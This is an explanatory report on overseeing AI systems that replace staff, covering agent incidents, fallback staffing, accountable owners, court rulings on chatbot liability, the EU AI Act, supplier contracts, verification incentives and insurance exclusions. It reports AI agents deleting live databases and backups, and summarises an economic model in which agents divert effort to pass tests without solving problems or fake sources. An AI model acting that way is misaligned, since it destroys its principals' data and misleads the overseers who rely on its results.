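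PocketOS could have prevented the deletion at no cost by storing the key where the agent couldn't read it. A key with narrower permissions might also have helped, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether one existed. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a key to one project or environment. He doesn't mention limiting which commands a key could run, so a key for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete that system's data. A nightly backup held with another company would have cut the gap in the bookings from three months to a day at most.

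Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both. A delay is often better than an approval request because it interrupts nobody and still leaves time to notice a mistake. It works for deletions and many payments, but less well for messages that have to arrive the same day.

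Railway had also had a warning eleven days earlier, on 13 April, when another customer lost a database and asked for help. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that the 48-hour window didn't apply to deletions sent by software. If that complaint had reached someone with the authority to extend the window to those deletions, Railway might have done so before PocketOS needed it.

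Similar incidents have happened at other firms. In February 2026 a coding agent at DataTalks.Club worked from an outdated file and deleted the live database along with its automatic backups, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026). Amazon's support team restored the data a day later from an internal copy. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both recovered their data because a supplier had a copy that the agent couldn't reach, but firms shouldn't count on a supplier having one. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work.

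### How long until someone can do the job by hand

When a firm stops its AI system, people have to do the work until the system is safe to restart. A firm that has dismissed the whole team may have nobody who can do it. It could try to hire people back, as Ford did with some of its engineers, but customers may not wait while it does.

The invented firm's old team cost $60,000 a month and finished 10,000 documents. Suppose it had ten people, each costing $6,000 and finishing 1,000 documents a month. The firm could prepare for a stoppage in several ways. The costs and times below are also invented.

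| Fallback | Extra cost a month | Time until work resumes | Documents a month by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who practise drafting | $600 | One day | 2,000 |
| Two extra staff on standby | $12,000 | One day | 2,000 |
| Five former employees on retainer | $2,500 | Two weeks | 5,000 |
| A newly hired team | Nothing until needed | Three months | 10,000 |

When the AI stops, the reviewers have nothing to review and can draft documents instead. They are a cheap backup because the firm already employs them. Under selective review, it spends $12,000 a month on checking, which would pay for two of the old staff. To stay in practice, the reviewers write 100 documents a month from scratch, at $6 each. The firm also uses those documents to update its figures on human errors.

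Standby staff are harder to justify. If each late document costs the firm $20, one standby worker saves it $20,000 in a month when the AI is down, so a monthly salary of $6,000 pays off only if the AI is down more than 30% of the time. If a late document costs $400, perhaps because it misses a court deadline, the threshold falls to 1.5%, or five to six days a year.

Two people can produce only a fifth of the usual volume, so the firm has to decide in advance which documents to produce first. It could use both the reviewers and the retainer to handle a longer stoppage. If it relied on hiring alone, up to 30,000 documents would be late over three months, which would cost $600,000 at $20 per late document.

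People who take the work back also need something to work from. PocketOS's customers could rebuild bookings from the traces that payments and emails had left in other systems. A firm should keep an up-to-date list of open cases, along with templates, source documents and logins that work without the AI. Once or twice a year, it can switch the AI off for a day and time how long staff take to send out a correct document. If it takes weeks, managers will be reluctant to stop a faulty system even when they should.

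## Deciding who answers for the AI's errors

A firm can choose who gives the order to stop a faulty AI system, but courts and regulators usually decide who pays for the damage it has already done. In most cases so far, they have made the firm pay.

### What an accountable owner needs

The accountable owner of the AI that drafts warehouse reports has to know the work well enough to recognise a serious error. She needs to know what kinds of errors reviewers find and how many appear in the random sample, but she doesn't need to read every report. An IT manager who has never read a lease would be a poor choice, because he couldn't tell how serious a wrong rent was.

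The person who answers for an AI system also needs time to read audit results, follow up complaints and approve changes to the AI's instructions. If this takes two hours a week for each system, someone responsible for twenty systems will spend a full forty-hour week on it. There should also be a deputy, because errors can come to light when the responsible person is off work. PocketOS's customers, for example, discovered their missing bookings on a Saturday.

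Finally, the owner needs the power to stop the system without asking anyone who would lose by it. Stopping the invented firm's AI for a day delays about 500 documents, at a cost of $20 each, or about $10,000 in total. If she has to defend that cost every time, she will wait until she is certain, and by then the errors may have reached hundreds of clients. The firm should agree in advance not to hold a reasonable false alarm against her.

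### Why the person rewarded for savings shouldn't judge quality alone

Suppose the manager who replaced the invented firm's old team gets a bonus of 10% of what the department saves. The department used to spend $60,000 a month on staff. It now pays for the AI and the checks, while other parts of the firm pay for the AI's errors.

| Process | Department's monthly saving | Manager's bonus | Firm's total cost, including ordinary errors |
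|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $55,000 | $5,500 | $85,000 |
| Riskiest 30% reviewed | $43,000 | $4,300 | $52,200 |
| Full review | $15,000 | $1,500 | $69,000 |

The manager earns the most when he checks none of the AI's work, which costs the firm $32,800 a month more than selective review. He could choose this without being dishonest, because the savings appear in his budget at once, while the errors show up months later as refunds in another department's budget. If he also decides what counts as an error, he may sincerely classify a wrong rent as a judgment call.

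If the decision went to someone who answers only for errors, she would instead review everything, at an extra $16,800 a month, because she wouldn't pay for the checks. A better arrangement is to charge the estimated cost of errors to the manager's budget and have someone outside the department make the estimate. That person draws the random sample, grades it and sends the results to both the manager and the manager's boss.

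### Putting the AI on the organisation chart

Some firms give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how carefully managers check the agent's work in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Wiles is at Boston University, and the others work at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice on adopting AI. The team surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow.

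In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, either job descriptions or budgets depending on their field. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, another that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups.

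Across the 813 managers in the analysis, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no detectable difference to any main result. The label mattered only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on an organisation chart. In that group, calling the AI an employee lowered the average review score, which rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms, from 44 to about 37 out of 100, a drop of 16%. It also reduced the share of responsibility for the documents that managers gave themselves by about 9 percentage points, from 51%, and raised the AI's share by about 8 points, from 19%.

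These managers were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review, from a base of 50%. Matthew Kropp of BCG calls this passing the buck. It may partly have been good judgment. The experiment paid managers for asking when they had found fewer than half the errors, and managers who saw the "employee" label found fewer errors. But a second review costs money, and the second reviewer may assume that the first one read the document properly.

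Some accounts of the study make the result look broader than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a magazine article from May, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, but does not say that this applied only to organisations with AI on their charts. Rogelberg's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) reports that the "AI employee" label made managers more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how their workplaces would use AI. In the March draft of the paper, those findings come from the survey, where managers whose leaders described AI as a colleague had more of these worries, perhaps because such firms had also cut more jobs. The experiment found no effect on worries about job security.

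The result for review quality is also uncertain. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI on their charts, that group had about 190 people, or about 60 per label. The descriptions also differed in more than the job title. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, while the manager had only "recently started using" the AI tool. People may check a system with a longer record less closely, whatever its title.

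In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible when it does something wrong. Her advice doesn't depend on the exact size of the effect. A firm can still call an agent ALEX-3, provided the owner's name appears beside it on the chart.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts don't have to follow a firm's organisation chart when they decide who is responsible for an error. The best-known ruling on a firm's responsibility for its chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to Toronto. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90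 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not claim the fare after travelling.

Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Press accounts often present his description as the airline's own claim. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and Rivers held the airline responsible for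 everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, carelessly made a misleading statement, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't supply them, so that defence failed.

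The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The sum was small because the case involved only one passenger. If 1,000 customers had relied on the same answer and each lost the same amount, the damages would have been C$650,880.

The ruling has limited legal weight. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and in a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called this one a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. National Magazine's *Bad chatbot* said the rules on AI and corporate liability probably wouldn't come from a small claims court. Moffatt's chat also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the false promise may have come from an outdated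 script rather than a hallucination.

But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. It rests partly on whether the firm took care, and Air Canada offered no evidence that it had tested the chatbot. A firm that kept records of its acceptance test and sampling audits would at least have some evidence of care.

### Later rulings on what AI tells the public

In 2026 a more senior court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, had wrongly told a user that the company's two managing directors, doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that a consumer organisation sued, and the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

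Aesthetify also argued that an outside developer had built the chatbot, that it worked autonomously, and that its source material contained no such claim. The court answered that the company had enough control over the chatbot, since it had easily got the answers changed after the complaint. The court added that a cosmetic treatment company should have expected people to ask about its doctors' qualifications. A firm that tests a chatbot should therefore include the questions that matter most to customers, even if its own documents contain nothing misleading about them. The court banned the false claims but allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

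Also in Germany, a regional court in Munich treated a search engine's AI-generated overviews as the operator's own content, making the operator directly liable for false statements in them that damage a company's reputation (LG München I, 2026).

A Chinese court reached the opposite result. A user who asked a chatbot about university admissions got a wrong campus address, then a "promise" of ¥100,000 if the answer proved wrong. The user sued the company that developed and ran the chatbot. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court didn't treat the AI's promise as the company's own, and that Chinese courts hold a provider liable for a wrong answer only if the provider was at fault.

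The chatbots' different purposes help reconcile the Canadian and Chinese decisions. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's own fares, and a customer would expect the airline to be right about those. The Chinese chatbot was a general one that people could ask about anything. A consulting firm that sends a client an AI-drafted report is much closer to Air Canada's position, because the client paid for that particular answer.

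DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026. But California has passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued guidance in November 2026 on how existing law applies to AI. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that firms are responsible for what their AI tools tell customers, including tools they bought.

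### The duty of the professional who signs

A professional who signs a document has a personal duty in addition to the firm's. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each brief. By filing it, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have, or will likely have, supporting evidence. The duty is the same whether a junior colleague or an AI system wrote the draft. If the lawyer breaks the rule, the law firm normally shares responsibility.

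The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since the states set the binding rules. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked an AI system's summaries against a small set of contracts and found them accurate need not reread every contract when the system summarises a larger set. A court filing needs more checking, because the lawyer must correct any false statement of law before it goes to the judge. The opinion also requires managers at law firms to set clear policies on AI and train their staff. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft, but not for the time the AI saved.

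Some courts have made the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Paying for a specialist research tool doesn't meet that duty by itself. The library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in leading legal research tools, though newer versions may do better.

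Finding a case in a database does not prove that it is real. In 2023 a judge attached an invented case to his decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent dispute of this kind. The two main American legal databases briefly loaded the fake case's full text, with working links, so a lawyer who searched for it that week would have found it.

More than one professional may be responsible for the same document. In the Delaware decision of November 2026, a judge found that all three lawyers on a brief with AI-invented authorities had broken the rules of professional conduct, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway, Law360 reports. In Couvrette, by contrast, the local lawyer had to pay a share of the other side's fees.

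The local lawyer in Delaware was found to have committed misconduct but was not fined. For a firm with a human reviewer, this means that receiving the work an hour before the deadline may reduce the penalty, but whoever signs it is still responsible for checking it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to deployers as well as developers, but mostly for uses that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 covers the firm that uses it. The deployer must:

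- follow the developer's instructions;
- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the developer if it poses a risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The people in the second item are close to the accountable owner described above, except that the article doesn't specifically mention time.

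High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit, pricing their life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits, and helping judges interpret the law. Writing management consultants' reports, drafting private lawyers' briefs and answering ordinary customer service questions generally aren't included. The Act would therefore usually classify an AI system that ranks analysts for dismissal as high-risk, but not one that writes reports in their place.

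A separate rule in Article 50 does cover some reports. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives publishers a reason to have a named reviewer, but the article doesn't specify how closely that person must read the text.

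The rules on banned uses have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Older guides may therefore be out of date, so a deployer should check its deadline in the current consolidated text of the Act.

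### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties and fines, but a person harmed by an AI system usually has to claim compensation under other laws. One is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective AI system can claim from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one under certain conditions. The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape this liability to the injured person.

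The directive will do little to help the client with the wrong freight figure. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and it covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or property used only for work. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software might therefore have a claim, but a retailer that opened a warehouse in the wrong region would have to rely on its contract with the consultant or on national negligence law.

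Most firms that deploy AI don't manufacture it, so the directive mainly affects their suppliers. But a firm that substantially modifies an AI product and then offers it to others can become liable as a manufacturer.

### What directors have to monitor

Directors may have to make sure that their company has a system for checking the AI's work, though they don't check individual reports themselves. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 decision, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a way of monitoring whether the company obeys the law, and not to ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to prove bad faith, not just a poor decision. Courts have also been reluctant to extend the duty to ordinary business risks. A board therefore faces little legal risk if its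 AI writes mediocre reports, but more if it knows that the AI is misleading consumers and does nothing.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that this duty may eventually stop requiring people to check AI's work. He imagines a company that sells automated tax advice. He thinks that if the software is better than human tax specialists, directors could probably meet their duty without having specialists check it. They would only have to make sure it stayed better than people, perhaps just by keeping it up to date.

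Part of this argument is persuasive. In the environmental simulation, sending cases to a reviewer who was less accurate than the AI made the results worse, so a law requiring such reviews would not protect anyone.

In a footnote citing the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, Fagan mentions the objection that boards must keep some discretion to overrule an AI system to which they delegate decisions. A board can't use that discretion unless someone in the company understands the work well enough to notice when the AI should be overruled. The objection concerns authority as well as accuracy, since the directors still answer for the decision even if the AI usually judges better than they do.

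Fagan's test also requires more checking than his example suggests. Directors can't know that software is still better than people unless someone measures both, and installing the latest update doesn't do that. Software that is better on average can also still make a rare $2 million error. Once there is good evidence of the AI's accuracy, his argument could justify ending the review of every document, but not the sampling audit that supplies that evidence. He is also predicting how the duty will develop, so a board that relied on his argument today would be taking a risk.

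### What a supplier contract leaves the firm to pay

A firm that has compensated a client may try to recover the money from its AI supplier. Standard software contracts usually leave it little to claim, because they commonly cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. AI suppliers also often make the customer responsible for checking the output. Some promise to cover copyright claims, but that promise doesn't extend to errors such as a wrong rent figure.

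The invented firm pays $5,000 a month for its AI, so a cap of this kind would be $60,000. If the AI put the wrong name on a guarantee and the firm lost $2 million, the supplier would owe at most 3% of the loss. To recover even that, the firm would have to show that the supplier broke the contract, and a supplier that never promised accurate documents may not have broken it.

The firm should compare this cap with the liability it has accepted to its own clients. If it is liable to a client for up to $1 million but can recover only $60,000 from the supplier, it bears the risk of the other $940,000, less whatever its insurance covers. It can lower the cap on its liability to clients, charge them more or check more of the work. Caps are often enforceable in contracts between businesses, but consumer law may override them in contracts with members of the public.

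A large customer can sometimes negotiate a higher liability cap for particular failures, such as the supplier changing the model without notice. Smaller firms mostly have to accept the standard terms, but they can still ask for things that are easy for the supplier to provide, such as access to logs and help investigating errors. Without these, a firm may be unable to prove whether the fault lay in the model, the supplier's software or its own instructions.

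### Who answers for the warehouse report

If an AI agent now drafts the warehouse report, the consulting firm could divide the duties like this:

| Duty | Who answers for it | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system and its error rate | Head of research, as accountable owner | Stop the system, refuse new uses and pay for more checks |
| The brief, and the promises made to the client | Partner in charge of the client | Move the deadline if the review isn't finished |
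| Review before release | Senior consultant who did not commission the report | Open every source and block the report |
| The property valuation | Licensed valuer | Examine the evidence and refuse to sign |
| Sampling audit | Someone outside the research team | Choose the sample and report to the managing partner |
| Access, spending limits and activity records | IT manager | Disable the agent's account at any hour |
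| Supplier contract | Finance director | Reject terms that leave too large a gap |
| Correcting an error that reached the client | Partner in charge of the client | Tell the client and offer a refund without the head of research's consent |
| Oversight of all these duties | Managing partner and the board | See the error figures and replace the accountable owner |

The firm should name a person and a deputy in each row of the table, and update it when someone leaves. Otherwise the head of research may resign and leave nobody with the authority to stop an AI system.

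In a firm of five people, one person may have to hold several roles. But whoever wrote the AI's instructions for a report still shouldn't review it, and nobody whose bonus depends on the savings should run the sampling audit. If no one else is available, the firm can pay an outside consultant. Checking ten of its 40 reports a year, at three hours each and $100 an hour, would cost $3,000.

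## Whether firms have enough reason to check

Checks and the people responsible for them cost money, so a profit-seeking firm will pay for them only if they save it more than they cost. If the firm bears the whole loss from every error, the amount of checking that is best for the firm is also best for everyone its errors affect. It doesn't need outside pressure, though it may still misjudge its error rate or reward the wrong manager. If customers or the public bear part of the loss, the firm will check too little.

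### When the firm bears a quarter of each loss

An error in one of the invented firm's documents costs $400, and so far the firm has paid all of it. Suppose it now pays only $100. Its clients lose the other $300 because they don't notice the error, can't prove it, or signed a contract that caps their claims.

| Process | Firm's monthly cost if it bears every loss in full | Firm's monthly cost if it bears a quarter | Monthly loss to clients if the firm bears a quarter |
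|---|---|---|---|
| Old team | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| AI, no review | $85,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| AI, riskiest 30% reviewed | $52,200 | $25,800 | $26,400 |
| AI, full review | $69,000 | $51,000 | $18,000 |

Unchecked AI is now the cheapest option for the firm. Dropping selective review saves the firm $800 a month but costs its clients another $33,600. Under the review rule, checking the riskiest 30% of documents pays for itself only if each error costs the firm more than about $107, or 27% of the loss the error causes. A firm that could rank those 3,000 documents more finely by risk might still check the riskiest few hundred.

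Bankruptcy can also shift losses onto other people. With the rare $2 million error included, full review was the cheapest process, at $81,000 a month. But a firm with $1 million in reserves can lose only that much, so the rare error costs it half as much on average. If the firm bears ordinary losses in full, its own monthly cost is $72,200 with selective review and $75,000 with full review, so it will choose selective review even though full review costs less when everyone's losses are counted.

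The fear of losing clients gives firms more reason to check. If a client worth $200,000 in future profit leaves over an error that cost it $400, the firm loses far more than the client did. The firm may even check more than is worthwhile overall, since much of the business it loses goes to a competitor. But concern for reputation protects clients only if they notice the error and know who made it.

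### When work is cheap to automate and too expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues build this conflict into a model of the whole economy. A firm gives a task to AI if that costs less than paying a worker. The firm checks the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for a check. These two conditions sort tasks into four groups, shown here with examples from the warehouse client.

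| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": copying rents from leases into a table | "Runaway Risk Zone": forecasting freight demand ten years ahead |
| Expensive to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": inspecting the warehouse roof | "Pure Tacit Zone": judging whether two local managers will get along |

In the simplified version of the model, each task has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and

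cost to automate = difficulty ÷ computing power

If a worker's wage is 1, AI is cheaper for the easier half of all tasks when computing power is 0.5, and for all tasks once it reaches 1. The cost of checking doesn't fall in the same way because it depends on human time. So as computing power grows, more work becomes cheap to automate but remains too expensive to check. Firms automate it anyway if they expect their share of the losses from errors to be smaller than the cost of checking.

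In this model, liability makes firms spend more on verification. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for expert reviewers where failure is expensive for the firm, as in health care, finance and defence. They expect that spending to collapse where many people each lose a little, or where nobody enforces the rules.

A footnote gives the reasoning in mathematical form. Each firm keeps adding checks, each more expensive than the last, until

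cost of one more check = firm's share of losses × losses that the check prevents

The best outcome for society is for a firm to check as much as it would if it bore all the losses from errors. If every check prevents the same loss, and the cost of one more check rises in proportion to the number already done, a firm that bears a quarter of the losses does a quarter of the checking it should.

Competition can further weaken firms' reason to check. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for checking, and firms that skip it can undercut those that don't. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with credible proof of checking.

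### Fewer junior posts, fewer future reviewers

A senior consultant can judge a freight forecast partly because she once made many of them herself. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms which give junior work to AI also remove the training of their future reviewers. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and express it as

yearly change in experience = routine work + practice − (rate of loss × current experience)

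Suppose, using invented numbers, that a profession gains 0.6 units of experience a year from routine work and loses 10% of its experience each year as people retire or forget. Its experience settles at 6 units. If AI takes over two-thirds of the routine work, experience falls toward 2 units. In this model, the cost of a check is inversely proportional to experience, so if pay stays the same, checks cost about 36% more after five years, 73% more after ten, and eventually three times as much. A firm that cuts its junior posts saves on salaries at once, while the shortage of reviewers develops over years.

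The equation has no term for learning by reviewing, so in the model a junior who spends a year comparing AI drafts with leases gains no experience. That seems too pessimistic. But in the coding experiment described earlier, programming skill mattered much more than experience with AI agents for how many silent errors people fixed. If reviewing teaches people more about AI tools than about the subject, the model may be roughly right.

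Catalini and colleagues cite 2025 research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others as evidence that junior jobs are disappearing. The research found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI, mainly in those where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. That doesn't show that reviewers have become scarcer or worse, since those effects would take longer to appear.

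An individual firm may have little reason to solve this problem, because the juniors it trains can leave for a competitor and every firm would rather hire reviewers trained elsewhere. Catalini and colleagues suggest practice on simulated cases as a substitute. The invented firm's reviewers already do something similar by drafting documents to stay in practice.

In the same model, firms also have a reason to check that doesn't depend on liability, because they can use reviewers' corrections as training data to improve their AI. Catalini and colleagues present this as a curse for experts, who help to automate their own jobs, but it also means that the employer benefits from a check beyond the errors it catches.

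### What Catalini and colleagues derive and what they assume

The model is theoretical, and several of its most striking conclusions come directly from its assumptions.

| Claim | Basis in the paper |
|---|---|
| AI becomes cheaper than people at every task | Follows from an assumed formula in which enough computing power overcomes any difficulty |
| A larger verification budget brings more work under review | Derived, but almost true by definition |
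| Liability raises that budget | Argued mostly in words; the core model takes the budget as given |
| Firms that bear only part of the losses check too little | Derived in a footnote, with the full treatment left for a later version |
| People do less routine work as AI improves | Assumed |
| Less routine work makes checks more expensive | Derived, on the assumption that people learn only by doing the work or practising it |
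| AI reviewers make hidden errors much worse | Assumed, through a large penalty for shared blind spots |

The invented firm's numbers support the claim that firms check too little when they are only partly liable for errors. That claim needs few assumptions, while the prediction that society will lose its ability to check AI needs many more. The core model also takes wages as given, and that assumption affects its results.

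### When owners buy too much verification

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) lets wages adjust and finds that owners don't always buy too little verification. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

In his model, each firm owns some AI capacity, and an AI agent decides how to use it. The agent can do useful work or divert capacity to something the owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent's reward depends on both the firm's profit and the agent's score on the unwanted task. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to reduce the agent's reward from diversion.

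Suppose one software firm spends more on verifying its AI agent's work. The agent does more useful work, and the firm plans to hire more engineers at the current wage to turn that work into products. If every firm does this, they compete for the same engineers and wages rise. Useful AI work then earns less profit than each owner expected, and because the agents value profit, they resume some of their diversion. Each owner has therefore paid for a gain that partly disappears. If this were the only effect, people would be slightly better off if all firms cut verification a little.

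But Pinter also considers risks common to all firms. An agent's unauthorised actions may damage systems that other firms use, so diversion across firms raises the chance of a loss that hits them all. Each owner ignores this shared risk because one firm barely changes it. When all firms verify more, the risk falls and firms can expect to keep more of their profit, which gives agents more reason to do useful work.

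Pinter's formulas imply that these gains are about four times as large as the wage effect in his numerical example, so more verification would help there. But that example includes a roughly 4% chance of losing half of all output. If the risk were much smaller, the wage effect could outweigh the gains.

Moving money from AI capacity to verification gives a clearer result. Suppose each firm has 100 units of capacity, and its agent uses 63 for useful work and diverts 37. The firm gives up one unit and spends the savings on verification, and the agent now diverts only 36. Useful work stays at 63, so firms don't need more engineers, and the shift avoids the wage increase that offsets some of the benefit of extra verification. Less diversion also makes a common loss less likely. Pinter proves this result for small shifts that all firms make together, starting from the mix each had chosen for itself.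 Without a common risk, the shift brings no gain.

The size of that risk is unknown. Pinter asked four AI models to assess a hypothetical group of software firms, and their twelve central assessments implied a 0.1–1.3% chance of a common loss in a year. Those figures are guesses, and he calls the exercise exploratory.

Pinter's result doesn't show that the invented firm checks enough when it bears a quarter of its losses. In his model, apart from the common risk, a firm's owner and workers bear the cost of diversion as lost output, and no client is left with a $300 loss. The model also excludes honest failures, so it covers an agent that diverts capacity by faking a source to satisfy a test, but not one that tries to copy a rent and gets it wrong. The wage effect is a reason for governments not to subsidise every kind of check, but it gives the manager of a single firm no reason to check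 less.

### Liability

If a change in the law raised the invented firm's share of each loss from a quarter to a half, unchecked AI would cost it $45,000 a month and selective review $34,600. A firm that now checks nothing would start checking its riskiest documents. It would do so once its share passed 27%, so a small increase in liability could be enough. But the law can't raise the share much if clients never discover the errors, or if each client loses too little to be worth a lawsuit.

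A firm that already reviews its riskiest 30% would pay $200 instead of $100 for each of the 88 errors that still get out, or another $8,800 a month. That money compensates people who suffered a loss, so it isn't wasted, but the legal fees on both sides are an extra cost.

The cost to careful firms depends on the kind of liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm owes nothing if a court accepts that it checked with reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for every error it causes, however careful it was. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, among other measures. This would spare courts from deciding how much checking is enough, but it could favour large firms that can afford big claims. Catalini and colleagues expect that a few firms with strong balance sheets may come to dominate work that needs reliable checking.

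### Insurers' exclusions and new AI cover

Insurance could turn a rare loss into a regular bill that depends on how well a firm checks. Suppose the invented firm bears every loss in full and an insurer covers its ordinary errors at cost. If the premium followed the error rate, selective review would lower it from $80,000 to $35,200 a month, saving far more than the $12,000 the checks cost. With a flat premium, the firm would save $12,000 by dropping the checks. Liability insurance pays only what the firm owes, so it can't make up for weak liability.

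Insurers have mostly responded by excluding AI losses. Ordinary business policies used to cover these losses because the wording didn't mention AI, a situation lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the company that drafts standard forms for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

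A wrong freight figure usually causes a financial loss instead. A consultant would cover that loss through professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions. AI exclusions now appear in that kind of policy too. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the insurance seller Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, including 2,369 already in force. Nearly all were in types of insurance that small businesses commonly buy, including errors and omissions.

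These counts don't show how many firms have lost cover. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, guidance from an association of insurance agents, points out that insurers may file a form without using it. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still didn't address AI. By contrast, in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a co-founder of Testudo, a company planning to sell AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately.

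An exclusion gives a firm that checks nothing a strong reason to start, because the firm now has to pay for its own errors. But the firm has to know about the exclusion, and most business clients haven't checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, makes a similar claim in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). An exclusion can also hurt the firm's clients. If an uninsured firm makes a $2 million error and has $1 million in reserves, its clients bear at least half the loss.

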